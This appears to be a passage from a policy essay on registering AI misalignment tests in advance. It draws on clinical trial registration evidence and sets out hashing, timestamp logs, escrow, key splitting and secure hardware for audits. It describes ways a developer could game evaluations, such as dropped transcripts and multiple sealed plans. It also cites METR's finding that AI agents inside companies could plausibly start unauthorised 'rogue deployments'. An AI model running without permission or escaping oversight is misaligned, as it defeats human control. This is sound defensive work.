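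Comparisons between registered and unregistered trials from the same period avoid some of these problems, but their results differ. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* examined 425 published trials with a result that could be judged favourable or unfavourable. Results were favourable in 31 of the 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of the 390 registered ones (64%). When trials registered only after researchers had begun measuring the primary outcome were counted as unregistered, the gap shrank to 76% against 64% and did not meet the study's standard for significance. Researchers who never register a trial may also be careless in other ways, so registration may not explain all of even the larger gap.

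*Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones, even after adjustment for size, blinding and industry sponsorship. This may be because companies registered trials early when they expected them to go well.

The funder also matters among registered trials. In *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases be Improved?*, 30 of 55 industry-funded trials (55%) met their main objective, compared with 7 of 28 others (25%). These trials counted as successes even if the treatment was only no worse than the alternative, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Kaplan and Irvin's 8%. But they suggest that the 8% partly reflects the kind of question a public institute chooses to fund. Registration probably reduces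 outcome switching, but by much less than the fall from 57% to 8% suggests.

### Did journals check the plans?

Registration can only prevent outcome switching if somebody compares the plan with the published report. Editors seem well placed to do this, since they see a paper before it is published and can reject it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested whether they did. The team compared all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015 with their protocols (the full written plans) or, where no early protocol was public, with their registry entries. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that lets authors change an outcome if they declare and explain the change. The team therefore counted any declared change as correct reporting.

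Even by that lenient standard, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without identifying them as new, more than five per trial. The team wrote a short, factual letter to the journal about each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes reported as planned | Letters sent | Letters published |
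|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter. The *BMJ* published its two letters as online comments and formally corrected one of the trial reports. The *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected every letter, although its papers had the best record on primary outcomes. Most of the discrepancies in its papers involved secondary outcomes, and the papers reported fewer than half of their secondary outcomes as planned.

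Editors at *Annals* objected that a plan can be wrong and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". That is true, but the team had asked researchers only to disclose departures from their plans, not to follow bad ones. Editors at *JAMA* thought that inaccurate registrations were more a matter for the people who ran the registries. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, which took the team between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* also cited lack of space, although the trial reports they published had included unplanned outcomes.

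The editors' better argument was to question whether the discrepancies mattered. *Annals* reviewed some of the articles and found nothing that would change their interpretation, and Goldacre and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether the discrepancies mattered. They do cite a 2015 systematic review which found that, in the studies that examined the question, switching had favoured significant results in half of the trials. So only some of these changes are harmless, and readers can't tell which unless they know the changes happened.

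A journal that prints a correction admits that its editors missed something, which gives it a reason not to print one. Any custodian that had already approved a developer's report would have a similar reason not to demand a correction. A published plan would achieve little if the only body able to demand a correction could refuse on the grounds that readers can check the report themselves.

COMPare also shows that outsiders can do such checks accurately. The team published its coding of every outcome, invited challenges, and learned of two errors among 756 discrepancies. It also added two outcomes to its own plan at the end of the study and declared both.

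One trial had three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, two in separate registries and one in the protocol. Timestamping protocols on a blockchain, as some researchers have proposed, would not have helped, because all three could have carried valid dates. A registry for AI tests would need a rule about which version counts.

The editors' rule has also failed to get every trial registered in advance. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017, around a decade after the rule began. Researchers had registered only 64% of them in advance. Within five years of completion, 81% had made results public in some form, but only 46% had results in the registry, compared with 69% that had a journal article. This gap suggests that academics respond more readily to the rewards of publishing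 than to a request to post results in a registry. It doesn't measure lawbreaking, because the US law did not cover all of these trials.

### Has the legal penalty worked?

By 2019, enough results were due under the 2007 law for researchers to measure compliance properly. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) concluded in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* that compliance was poor and not improving. They downloaded the whole registry repeatedly between March 2018 and September 2019 and wrote software to identify the trials the law covered. They excluded a trial if a missing field made it unclear whether its results were due.

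The study covered 4,209 trials. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of these (40.9%) and either on time or late for 2,686 (63.8%). The other 1,523 had no results in the registry. The proportion on time had stopped rising in July 2018. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest proportion on time, at 31.4%.

DeVito and colleagues also compared compliance across sponsors. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors, and nearly twelve times as high for the sponsors with the most trials as for those with the fewest. Much of the failure is probably due to disorganisation, since a large company has staff whose job is to file results and a doctor running a single trial does not. But once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely than other sponsors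 to leave it unreported. This is consistent with companies deliberately withholding a few unwelcome results, although motive can't be determined from the registry.

A trial registry can reveal that a result is missing. DeVito and colleagues could count 1,523 unreported trials because sponsors had listed the trials beforehand. Outsiders have no such list of the misalignment tests that AI developers have run. The law also holds sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their entries, so a sponsor that looks overdue because it never updated its completion date is still in breach.

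DeVito and colleagues estimated that the government could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019 if it had enforced the rules strictly, but it had collected nothing. *Transforming Clinical Trial Results Reporting in the United States*, a paper from the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, later put the uncollected total at $62 billion. These sums are rather theoretical, because the daily fine can't begin until 30 days after the FDA sends a formal notice, and the agency hardly ever sends one.

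Before sending a formal notice, the FDA sends a "pre-notice" inviting the sponsor to fix the problem. By late April 2026 it had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. In March 2026 more than 3,000 trials appeared to be missing required results. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page also listed eight formal notices in mid-2026, sent to five companies, a foundation and two individual doctors, and it listed no penalties. In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

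The FDA chose this approach deliberately. In 2018 one of its analysts told DeVito and colleagues that it wanted voluntary compliance "without having to resort to legal action". Universities Allied for Essential Medicines later petitioned the agency to send more notices, impose fines when appropriate and publish its pre-notices. The FDA (2024) granted the petition in part, making the pre-notices public but citing its discretion in refusing to commit to fines, as Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* explains.

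The formal notices seem to get the companies that receive them to report their results. TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* describes two cases. Acceleron Pharma published the results of a cancer drug trial behind a paywall in 2019, but added them to the registry only after the FDA threatened it with a fine in 2021. Ocugen, whose eye drug had failed in its trial, received a notice in 2022 and submitted the data within the 30 days allowed. These are only two companies, but they suggest that a regulator may not need to collect a fine if a sponsor expects one, though few sponsors have had reason to.

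Compliance is still poor. In April 2026 the FDA reported that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. The most comparable figure from 2019 is the 36% of trials that had never reported results. The two analyses define the covered trials differently, so the actual improvement may be smaller or larger than the difference between these figures. The FDA's figure also excludes trials that reported late, and a late result can be of little use to a doctor who has already been prescribing the drug.

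### Publicity and reminders

DeVito and colleagues run a public website, the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which names each overdue trial and its sponsor and adds up the fines the government could have imposed. The institute's researchers built it because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance. The site was already running in 2018, when the proportion of trials reported on time levelled off, so exposure alone produced no obvious improvement in its first year or so. Compliance might have been worse without the site, but there is no comparison group to test this.

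Private reminders have a better reputation. Sensible Medicine's *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem* describes how Europe's drug regulator began emailing investigators whose results were missing, although it had no legal power to make them report. Reporting rates rose substantially, even for very old trials, and rose most in countries where the national regulator also sent reminders. Those national regulators may have been more active in general, which would make the reminders look more effective than they were. Till Bruckner, founder of the campaign group TranspariMED, considers such reminders highly effective.

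On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages about reporting trial results to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Bruckner expected hundreds of missing results to appear. DeVito also welcomed the messages. In The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, he said, "You don't need to threaten to sue them", because letting people know might scare enough of them into reporting.

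Reminders work on people who forgot to report or never knew they had to, so they wouldn't help with an AI developer that knowingly dropped 400 transcripts from its analysis. Publicity might do more in that case, because there are only a few large developers, and journalists, customers and competitors already read their safety reports. But the reaction would have to hurt the company. The journals in COMPare are also few and famous, and two of them had their discrepancies listed on a public website and still published none of the letters.

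### Registration in psychology and economics

Registration in these fields is mostly voluntary, with no regulator and no fines. The journal *Psychological Science* began awarding a "Preregistered" badge to papers with a registered plan. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen et al., 2021) checked all 27 studies that carried the badge between February 2015 and November 2017. Only two had followed their plans completely. Of the rest, one disclosed every deviation, 15 disclosed only some, and nine disclosed none. The deviations mostly concerned sample size, the rules for excluding data and the statistical analysis. The developer in the invented example changed the sample size and the exclusion rules.

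These psychologists had volunteered to register, had no product to sell, and knew that readers could look up their plans, so probably few of them meant to mislead anyone. Some probably thought the changes too small to mention, and others may not have reread the plan when they wrote the paper. A custodian should therefore expect undeclared deviations even from honest developers. The psychologists earned the badge by having a plan. Rewarding them for following it, or for listing each departure from it, would have required someone to compare the paper with the plan.

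The evidence from economics concerns how much detail a plan needs. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. "P-hacking" means adjusting an analysis until the result counts as statistically significant. If many researchers do it, too many published results fall just past the significance threshold and too few fall just short of it. Publication bias, where journals or authors discard insignificant results, also distorts the distribution of published results.

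Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that registration by itself reduced either problem. Many registrations contained too little detail to limit what the researchers did later. The signs of both problems were weaker where researchers had also filed a pre-analysis plan, a document that sets out the intended variables and statistical tests. Economists who write such plans may already be more careful, which could explain some of the difference, but a vague registration is still unlikely to restrain anyone.

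Clinical trial registries partly constrain how researchers analyze their results. They require researchers to name a primary outcome, which makes it harder to switch to a different one afterwards, but an entry may not specify how the researchers will handle exclusions or missing data.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Medicine's most successful way of getting trial plans registered has been for journal editors to refuse unregistered trials. This changed behaviour across the world because drug companies want their trials in the respected journals that doctors read, and academics need publications for their careers. Journal editors have no such power over AI developers, who publish their misalignment tests in system cards on their own websites. To get those tests registered, someone else would have to make registration a condition of something that developers want.

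A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must submit its trials to the FDA, whose staff examine the evidence, so a trial missing from ClinicalTrials.gov may still have been reviewed. The poor compliance figures would be more alarming if the registry were the only safeguard against bad drugs. Approval of an AI model does not depend on a registered misalignment analysis in the way that drug approval depends on trials, and an AI registry would have no such review behind it unless a government or a contract provided for one.

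An AI registry would also need shorter deadlines than a clinical trial registry. The US law allows a year to report trial results, and *The Lancet* took about five months to print a correction, while Anthropic's scaling policy originally called for a new round of evaluations every three months. A developer that reported a misalignment result a year after the test might be describing a model it had already replaced. Results would need to be due within days or weeks, and before release wherever possible, and the registry's custodian would need to judge deviations just as quickly.

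Speed also makes it much easier to register an analysis after seeing the results and pretend that the plan came first. A company can't secretly run a trial with thousands of patients, look at the outcome and then register the trial as if it were about to begin, because hospitals, ethics committees and patients would know when it started. But a developer can run a probe over 2,000 transcripts in private, adjust the threshold until the count looks acceptable, and register the plan the next morning. The registration date would be genuine, but it would be very weak evidence that the developer hadn't already seen the results. A custodian could guard against this by requiring the registered analysis to use new transcripts, from scenarios that the custodian supplies or selects only after the developer has registered.

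In other ways, a registry would be easier to enforce for AI than for clinical trials. The FDA monitors thousands of sponsors, many of them universities or individual doctors with little administrative help. A registry for the most advanced models would cover a handful of wealthy companies, which resemble the large sponsors with the best reporting records. If checking a model's report against its plan took seven hours, as long as COMPare's slowest trial, one person could check several releases a week. Re-running the analysis would take longer but would still cost far less than repeating a heart trial.

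## What can timestamps, public registries and escrow guarantee?

Cryptography can handle most of what is needed to fix, date and seal a plan, for less than a cent and without anyone having to trust the developer. Re-running the analysis is harder because someone outside the developer's team needs the model, data and code, or at least a way to check what the developer did with them.

### Sealing the example plan

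A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file, so a developer can publish the hash to commit to a plan that it keeps secret for now.

The developer in the invented example would seal its plan as follows:

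1. Save the finished plan, with its 2,000 transcripts and its limit of 35 flags, as a file that nobody will edit again.
2. Generate a salt, which is a random string of a fixed length, say 256 bits.
3. Put the salt in front of the plan and compute the hash of the two together.
4. Publish the hash and have an independent party date it.
5. Run the test.
6. Publish the plan and the salt, so that anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the one from step 4.

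If the developer changed "35" to "55" after the test, the hashes would not match. The developer also couldn't create a different plan with the same hash, because, as Himmelstein explains in *The most interesting case of scientific irreproducibility?*, no current technology can produce two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

The salt stops outsiders from guessing the plan. Suppose the developer always uses the same template, so someone who has read its earlier plans doesn't know only the number of transcripts and the limit. If there are 10,000 possible numbers of transcripts and 200 possible limits, there are two million possible plans. Without a salt, an ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes and see which one matched the published hash. With a 256-bit salt, the guesser would have to try about 10^77 salts for each plan.

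Krägeloh, Bartholomew and Medvedev (2026), in *Quantum-resistant timestamping for open science*, give researchers step-by-step instructions for this kind of sealing, but leave out the salt. They argue that a public hash is no security risk because nobody can reverse it. That is true of a long file that nobody could guess, but if the file is a form with a few blanks, someone could hash possible answers until one matches.

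The salt needs a fixed length because the hash covers the salt and the plan as a single string. Otherwise the developer could claim that the plan's opening lines were part of the salt, and so drop an awkward condition.

Most of the remaining risks are ordinary. Krägeloh and colleagues warn that autosaving or converting a file can change its hash, and that a hash proves nothing once the original file is lost. They describe hash-generating websites as the simplest tool, but a developer should not paste a confidential plan into a third party's website.

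### Dating the hash

If the hash appears only on the developer's website, readers must trust the developer about its date. A public registry such as the Open Science Framework is better, but its dates depend on the platform's servers. Krägeloh and colleagues point out that if an attacker or an administrator altered a record there, nobody could establish the original date independently.

A timestamping authority is a service that signs hashes. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), known as RFC 3161, sets out the standard procedure. The developer sends only a hash of the plan, so the authority never sees the plan itself. The authority returns a token containing the hash and the time, signed with a key that it uses only for timestamps. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets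 a baseline accuracy of one second or better.

This method depends on the authority's key. Anyone who stole it could sign tokens with false dates, so nobody could rely on any token signed with that key. Adams and colleagues suggest getting tokens from two authorities, or having the authority keep an audit trail that may help to separate genuine tokens from backdated ones. A key also stays secure for only a limited time, so a developer that might need the proof in court years later should have its tokens stamped again. The standard also forbids the authority from identifying the requester in the token, so a token does not show whose plan it is.

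The developer could instead put the hash in a Bitcoin transaction. Bitcoin's ledger is a chain of blocks, with a new one added about every ten minutes. Each block contains a hash of the one before, and thousands of computers hold copies, so old entries are extremely hard to change.

Bitcoin reliably records the order of blocks, but their stated times can be hours out, and a later block can carry an earlier time. As Szalachowski (2018) explains in *Towards More Reliable Bitcoin Timestamps*, the network accepts a block if its stated time is later than the median of the previous eleven blocks and less than two hours ahead of the network's own time. An error of a few hours hardly matters for a heart trial that runs for years. But a developer can score 2,000 stored transcripts in an afternoon, so the same error could hide the fact that it registered its plan after scoring them.

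Szalachowski's solution combines a timestamping authority with a blockchain. The authority signs a timestamp for the newest block, someone puts a hash of that timestamp into the next block, and the authority then timestamps that block too. The second block must have appeared between the two signed times, which are usually about ten minutes apart.

Blockchain timestamps cost little. Krägeloh and colleagues use a different blockchain, Algorand, where a dollar pays for more than 4,500 entries. They chose it because its signatures should withstand quantum computers, which could one day forge those on older blockchains. That risk matters little for a plan that the developer will open within weeks.

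A transparency log is a public record to which the operator can add entries, but from which it can't remove any unnoticed. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe one for the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites, and note that the same design could record any kind of data. The log is a Merkle tree, in which the operator hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, until a single hash, the root, remains. Here is a log with seven plans, where P1 to P7 are the hashes of the individual plans and each letter is the hash of the two items below it:

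```
              root
            /      \
           k        l
         /   \     /  \
        g     h   i    P7
       / \   / \  / \
      P1 P2 P3 P4 P5 P6
```

To prove that the fourth plan is in the log, the operator supplies P3, g and l. The reader hashes the plan to get P4, combines it with P3 to get h, combines h with g to get k, and combines k with l. If the result equals the published root, the plan is in the log. In a log with a million entries, the proof would need only about 20 hashes.

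The reader can also check that nobody has rewritten the log. Its root was k when it contained only four plans. Someone who saved k at the time can combine it with l and compare the result with today's root. The two would not match if the operator had altered or removed any of those four plans.

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show different ones to different people. Laurie and colleagues therefore treat the operator as a party that users have to trust, and leave the solution to others. One solution is for outsiders to compare roots. The IETF's draft standard *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) has other parties verify that the log is operating correctly and add their own signatures. They may also keep a copy of the log. An AI institute and a few universities could do this for a log of misalignment plans with little effort.

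### The blockchain paper that didn't work

In February 2016 two British doctors, Irving and Holden, proposed using Bitcoin to stop outcome switching in clinical trials. In *How blockchain-timestamped protocols could improve the trustworthiness of medical science* (2016), they computed a hash of the registered protocol of a trial that others had already reported, and recorded it using a Bitcoin wallet. They reported that this took less than five minutes and cost nothing, and that a second researcher had reproduced the result. The paper got favourable press coverage, including in *The Economist*.

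The idea came from Benjamin Carlisle, a doctoral student at McGill University, who had described it on his blog in August 2014. Retraction Watch's *Plagiarism concerns raised over popular blockchain paper on catching misconduct* (2016) reports that the first version of the paper did not cite him, although it shared some of his wording. After he complained to the journal, Irving and Holden published a second version that credited him with the method and cited his post eight times.

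Carlisle's method uses the hash of the protocol as a Bitcoin private key, the secret number from which software derives a payment address. Anyone who later has the protocol can derive the same address and see when it first received money. Himmelstein tried this with the doctors' file and got addresses that nobody had ever used. The doctors had entered the hash as their wallet's password, but the wallet had generated its own random key. Wallet passwords are never recorded on the blockchain, so nothing on it depended on the protocol.

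In *RETRACTION* (2017), Irving and Holden withdrew all three versions of the paper because the methodology had been "deemed to be unreliable". Carlisle's method was not at fault, but the first two reviewers had approved the paper without examining its cryptography, and the journal took about 15 months to announce a retraction.

An AI developer could make a similar mistake with a sealed plan, and nobody would find out until the developer tried to open it. An honest developer would then look dishonest. The developer should therefore give a copy of the plan and salt to a custodian on the day it seals the plan, and the custodian should recompute the hash before accepting the registration.

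### What a valid timestamp leaves open

Even a perfect timestamp proves only that a file existed by a certain time. Himmelstein notes that it can't show who wrote the file, whether it existed earlier, or whether its owner had timestamped other versions. Krägeloh and colleagues add that if a researcher manipulates data before timestamping it, the result is a permanent record of manipulated data.

The date also doesn't show that the developer followed the plan, so somebody still has to check the report against it. The developer could also have run the test privately before sealing the plan. Unpredictable public data can help with this second problem. The plan could list 1,000 possible scenarios and commit the developer to using the hash of a Bitcoin block that doesn't exist yet to choose 80 of them. Nobody could know the selection in advance, and nobody would have to trust a custodian to make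 it. But a developer could still run all 1,000 scenarios beforehand and set its limit to suit the results. Scenarios that the custodian writes and withholds until registration are safer.

### Ten sealed plans

A developer can also cheat with plans that it wrote before the test. Suppose that it seals ten versions of the example plan that differ only in their limits, which are 25, 30, 35 and so on up to 70 flags. The test produces 52 flags, which six of the plans would count as evidence of deception and four would not. The developer publishes the plan with the limit of 55, along with its salt, and explains that it had allowed for similar transcripts within each scenario. Every check succeeds, and outsiders see the other nine plans only as strings of 64 random-looking characters.

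Sealing several plans with different limits and opening only a flattering one is worse than running several analyses and reporting the cleanest, which works only if one of them happens to come out clean. If the sealed limits cover every plausible result, the developer is certain to have a flattering plan to open.

Irving and Holden conceded that someone could prepare several protocols in advance, but thought this would take considerable planning and leave a public trail. Neither is much of a deterrent here. Changing one number in a file takes seconds, and at Algorand's prices ten entries cost about a fifth of a cent. The trail doesn't help if nobody can connect the entries. The developer can post them from different accounts or use a timestamping authority, whose tokens don't name the requester, and the salts hide that the plans are nearly identical.

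In *Setting the record straight on Proof-of-Publication* (2014), the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd called timestamping the weaker predecessor of proof of publication. A reader of a misalignment report needs evidence that no rival plan is hidden elsewhere, which a timestamp doesn't provide.

### One log, and every entry opened

The best remedy is to give each developer a single numbered log and recognise no plan outside it. The developer signs each entry, and the log assigns the next number. If the developer opens entry 7 of 10, everyone can see that the other nine exist. It can still seal plans elsewhere, but it gains nothing because it can't cite them. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues) already standardises logs of this kind for signed statements, each with one issuer.

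The log also needs a rule about which plan counts, such as the last one entered before the test begins. Earlier versions should stay in the log. The developer can then amend its plan as often as it likes, but can't choose among the versions after seeing the result. Each entry should carry a public label that identifies the model and the test. Otherwise, the developer could present ten versions of one plan as plans for ten different tests.

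Every entry must also have an opening date, even if the company abandons the test or never releases the model. Otherwise, a developer could justify keeping an embarrassing plan sealed by saying it had cancelled the project. Opening all the entries would expose the ten limits straight away.

To enforce the opening date, the registry could take a deposit for each entry and return it when the developer publishes a plan and salt that match the hash. If the deposit were $1 million, leaving nine plans sealed would cost $9 million. That would hurt a small research group far more than a large developer, which might pay it to protect a valuable release. The registry should also count any entry that stays sealed as an adverse result, and keep its own copy of each plan so no developer can claim to have lost the file.

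The registry's operator might waive these rules for a favoured company. Microsoft addresses this in its transparency log by running the entry rules inside secure hardware that also holds the keys for signing receipts. The operator can't skip the checks for one submission without compromising the hardware. A registry could use the same design to refuse any entry that lacked a signature, a label or a deposit.

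### Public plans and sealed plans

None of this would be necessary if developers published their plans in full before testing. They could not then choose which plans to reveal, and statisticians could criticise the plans while there was still time to change them, which is impossible when plans are sealed. In the example, somebody would probably have pointed out that a limit of 35 does not account for clustering.

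But a published plan can help a model pass the test. Developers train models on text from the web, so a description of the 80 scenarios could enter a later model's training data, and that model might recognise them. The risk is smaller for a model that finished training before the plan appeared, unless it can search the web during the test. Developers want to reuse scenarios with later models, though, because they can't easily compare models that faced different ones. Some plans also describe dangerous capabilities or reveal commercial secrets.

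Most of the details that a developer might be tempted to change are harmless to publish. Knowing that the limit is 35 flags or that only crashed runs will be excluded would help a model little, but the text of the scenarios and the probe itself could help it a great deal. A sensible default would be to publish the sample size, exclusions and decision rule immediately and seal the rest.

If a developer has sealed the whole plan, a Merkle tree lets it open one part at a time. The tree above holds the example plan's seven parts, from the model version to the rule for amendments. The developer publishes only the root. To open the fifth part, the decision rule, it reveals that part and the hashes P6, P7 and k. Readers can then check the rule against the root without seeing the scenarios. Each part needs its own salt, because otherwise someone could guess a short rule like "more than 35 flags"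 and check the guess against its hash.

The compulsory opening date is a problem for scenarios the developer wants to reuse. The developer could open them only to the custodian and approved evaluators, but everyone else would then have to take the custodian's word that the scenarios match the hash and are fair. I would accept this for scenarios, and for details that could help someone cause serious harm, but not for the numerical rules.

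Sealing also does not hide the plan from the developer, which could, perhaps by accident, train the model to pass the test. The only way to prevent this is for someone else to write and hold the test scenarios.

### What to put in escrow

Escrow means depositing material with a neutral party that releases it only when agreed conditions are met. Businesses have long used it to protect customers who depend on a supplier's software. The supplier deposits the source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt. A careful agent also checks that the deposit is complete and tries to build the program from it, since an outdated or partial copy would be no use to the customer.

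For a registered analysis, the deposits might look like this:

| Deposit | When | Who may use it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and salt | At registration | The public, on the opening date |
| Model snapshot | Before the test | An approved auditor, who may run it but not copy it |
| All 2,000 transcripts and their activations | Before anyone scores them | An approved auditor, if someone disputes the report |
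| Probe and analysis code | Before the developer sees the labels | An approved auditor, to repeat the count |
| Labels for control transcripts | Before the test, by the custodian | The developer, after it deposits its code and scores |

Depositing the transcripts would have made the most difference in the example, because it would have exposed the 24 flags in the dropped transcripts. The developer could still argue that it was right to drop those transcripts, but an auditor could check that argument against them.

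Withholding the labels works like blinding in a clinical trial. The custodian takes transcripts from a reference model that is known to lie, adds honest ones, and mixes them with the developer's 2,000 without marking which are which. The developer freezes its code, scores everything and deposits the scores. The custodian releases the labels only after that, and comparing them with the scores shows how many lies the probe caught and how often it gave false alarms. The developer can't adjust the probe to do well on this check because it doesn't know the labels beforehand.

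Benchoufi and Ravaud, in *Blockchain technology for improving clinical research quality*, propose enforcing a similar order in medicine. Researchers would timestamp the statistical plan before unblinding the data and timestamp a frozen copy of the code, and software would permit the analysis only once the database was frozen. They warn that ordinary version-control tools are not enough, because users can change the dates in them. The software can enforce the order only of the steps it records, so someone could still run the analysis earlier on a private copy of the data.

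Storage costs very little. If the transcripts contain 40 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) and the developer saves 10,000 numbers for each, at two bytes per number, the total is 800 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Security is the expensive part, because each additional copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) is another target for theft. The weights are a developer's most valuable secret, and a thief who had them could run the model without its safeguards.

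The developer could avoid making another copy of the weights by depositing only a hash of them and promising to produce the matching file on request. But nobody could make the developer produce weights it had deleted, so the contract would need to treat a missing snapshot as an adverse result, as with a sealed plan that is never opened.

The terms of release are likely to cause more disputes than they do in software escrow. Bankruptcy, a common trigger there, is easy to establish, but the parties may disagree about whether dropping 400 transcripts was a breach. If the contract allows release after a "material deviation", the developer can dispute in court whether a deviation was material, and a cautious escrow agent will release nothing until the judge decides. By then the developer may have replaced the model. Triggers that need no judgement would be better, such as a missed opening date,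 a hash that doesn't match, or a written request from an auditor named in the contract. The first release should go to that auditor in confidence, because the developer would lose little if the request proved unjustified. An arbitrator could decide within days whether to allow any wider release.

### Splitting the key

If one agent holds the key to an encrypted deposit, that agent can leak the deposit, lose the key or give in to pressure from the developer. The solution is to split the key among several holders so that, for example, any three of five can recover it.

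The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose the key is 7. Whoever splits it chooses a random parabola that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 2x + x². The five holders receive its values at x = 1 to 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. The first three holders can recover the key by calculating 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7, and a similar formula works for any other three. Two holders can't recover it, because for every possible key there is a parabola that fits their two values. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only remainders after division by a large prime, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

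The five holders might be the developer, an AI institute, an outside auditor, a commercial escrow agent and a university. The developer alone could then neither open the deposit nor block its release. If each holder had an independent 5% chance of being hacked or corrupted, the chance of at least three shares being compromised would be about 0.1%. If each had an independent 10% chance of being unavailable when needed, release would fail about 0.9% of the time. But the risks are not independent, since several holders may use the same software or have to obey the same government.

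A developer that split the key itself could hand out useless numbers, and nobody would notice until the day of the release. The holders should therefore test their shares on a small encrypted file when they receive them. Once three holders combine their shares on an ordinary computer, whoever controls that computer can copy the key and everything it unlocks.

### Running the audit in secure hardware

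Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner can't look into. The processor can sign an attestation, a statement that includes a hash of the program it loaded. Holders of a split key could combine their shares in this sealed area, and an auditor could test a developer's model there without either of them seeing the other's secrets.

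In the example, the developer would publish a hash of the model's weights, and the custodian would publish hashes of the scenarios and the analysis code. Each would send its files to the sealed area in encrypted form. The hardware would run the 2,000 transcripts, apply the probe and sign a result of 52 flags together with all the hashes. Readers could then check that this code had produced this number from this model. The developer couldn't exclude 400 transcripts unnoticed, because doing so would change the code and therefore its hash. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a prototype that ran standard safety benchmarks on an open Llama model in this way. Doing this for the largest models is harder, because they run on many chips at once and every chip must be in the protected system.

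An attestation identifies the model that was tested, but customers may be using another one. To rule this out, the servers that run the public model would have to attest to the same hash of the weights. The developer might also test ten snapshots and publish only the best result. The hardware should therefore send a receipt for every run to the developer's numbered log before it reveals the result.

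The arrangement depends on the chip's manufacturer and on the secrecy of the keys inside the chip. Microsoft says attestation can reveal any compromise of the hardware behind its log, but an attacker who extracts the attestation key can sign false statements that look genuine. Researchers have repeatedly broken such systems, sometimes with cheap equipment attached to the machine. This matters particularly for AI audits, because the developer would normally own the building and could spend as long as it wanted with the machine. An independent data centre could host the audit, but the developer would then have to send its encrypted weights off-site.

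## What control do outside evaluators have over their findings?

Even with sealed plans and secure hardware, only people can do some of the work, such as reading the 400 dropped transcripts and deciding whether there was a good reason to drop them. An outside evaluator can do this only if the company lets it see the evidence, and readers benefit only if the evaluator may publish what it finds. In 2026, evaluators had to negotiate with the companies for both access and the right to publish, and the terms changed considerably during the year.

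*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

Companies often controlled publication too. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. If a report published on those terms contains few findings, readers can't tell whether the company objected to others.

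### A report that no company could veto

METR had already tried better terms in a pilot that ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report about all four, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

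METR's main conclusion was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but not to make them highly robust. No company had the right to approve the public report. METR sent each one a draft as notice a week before publication, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

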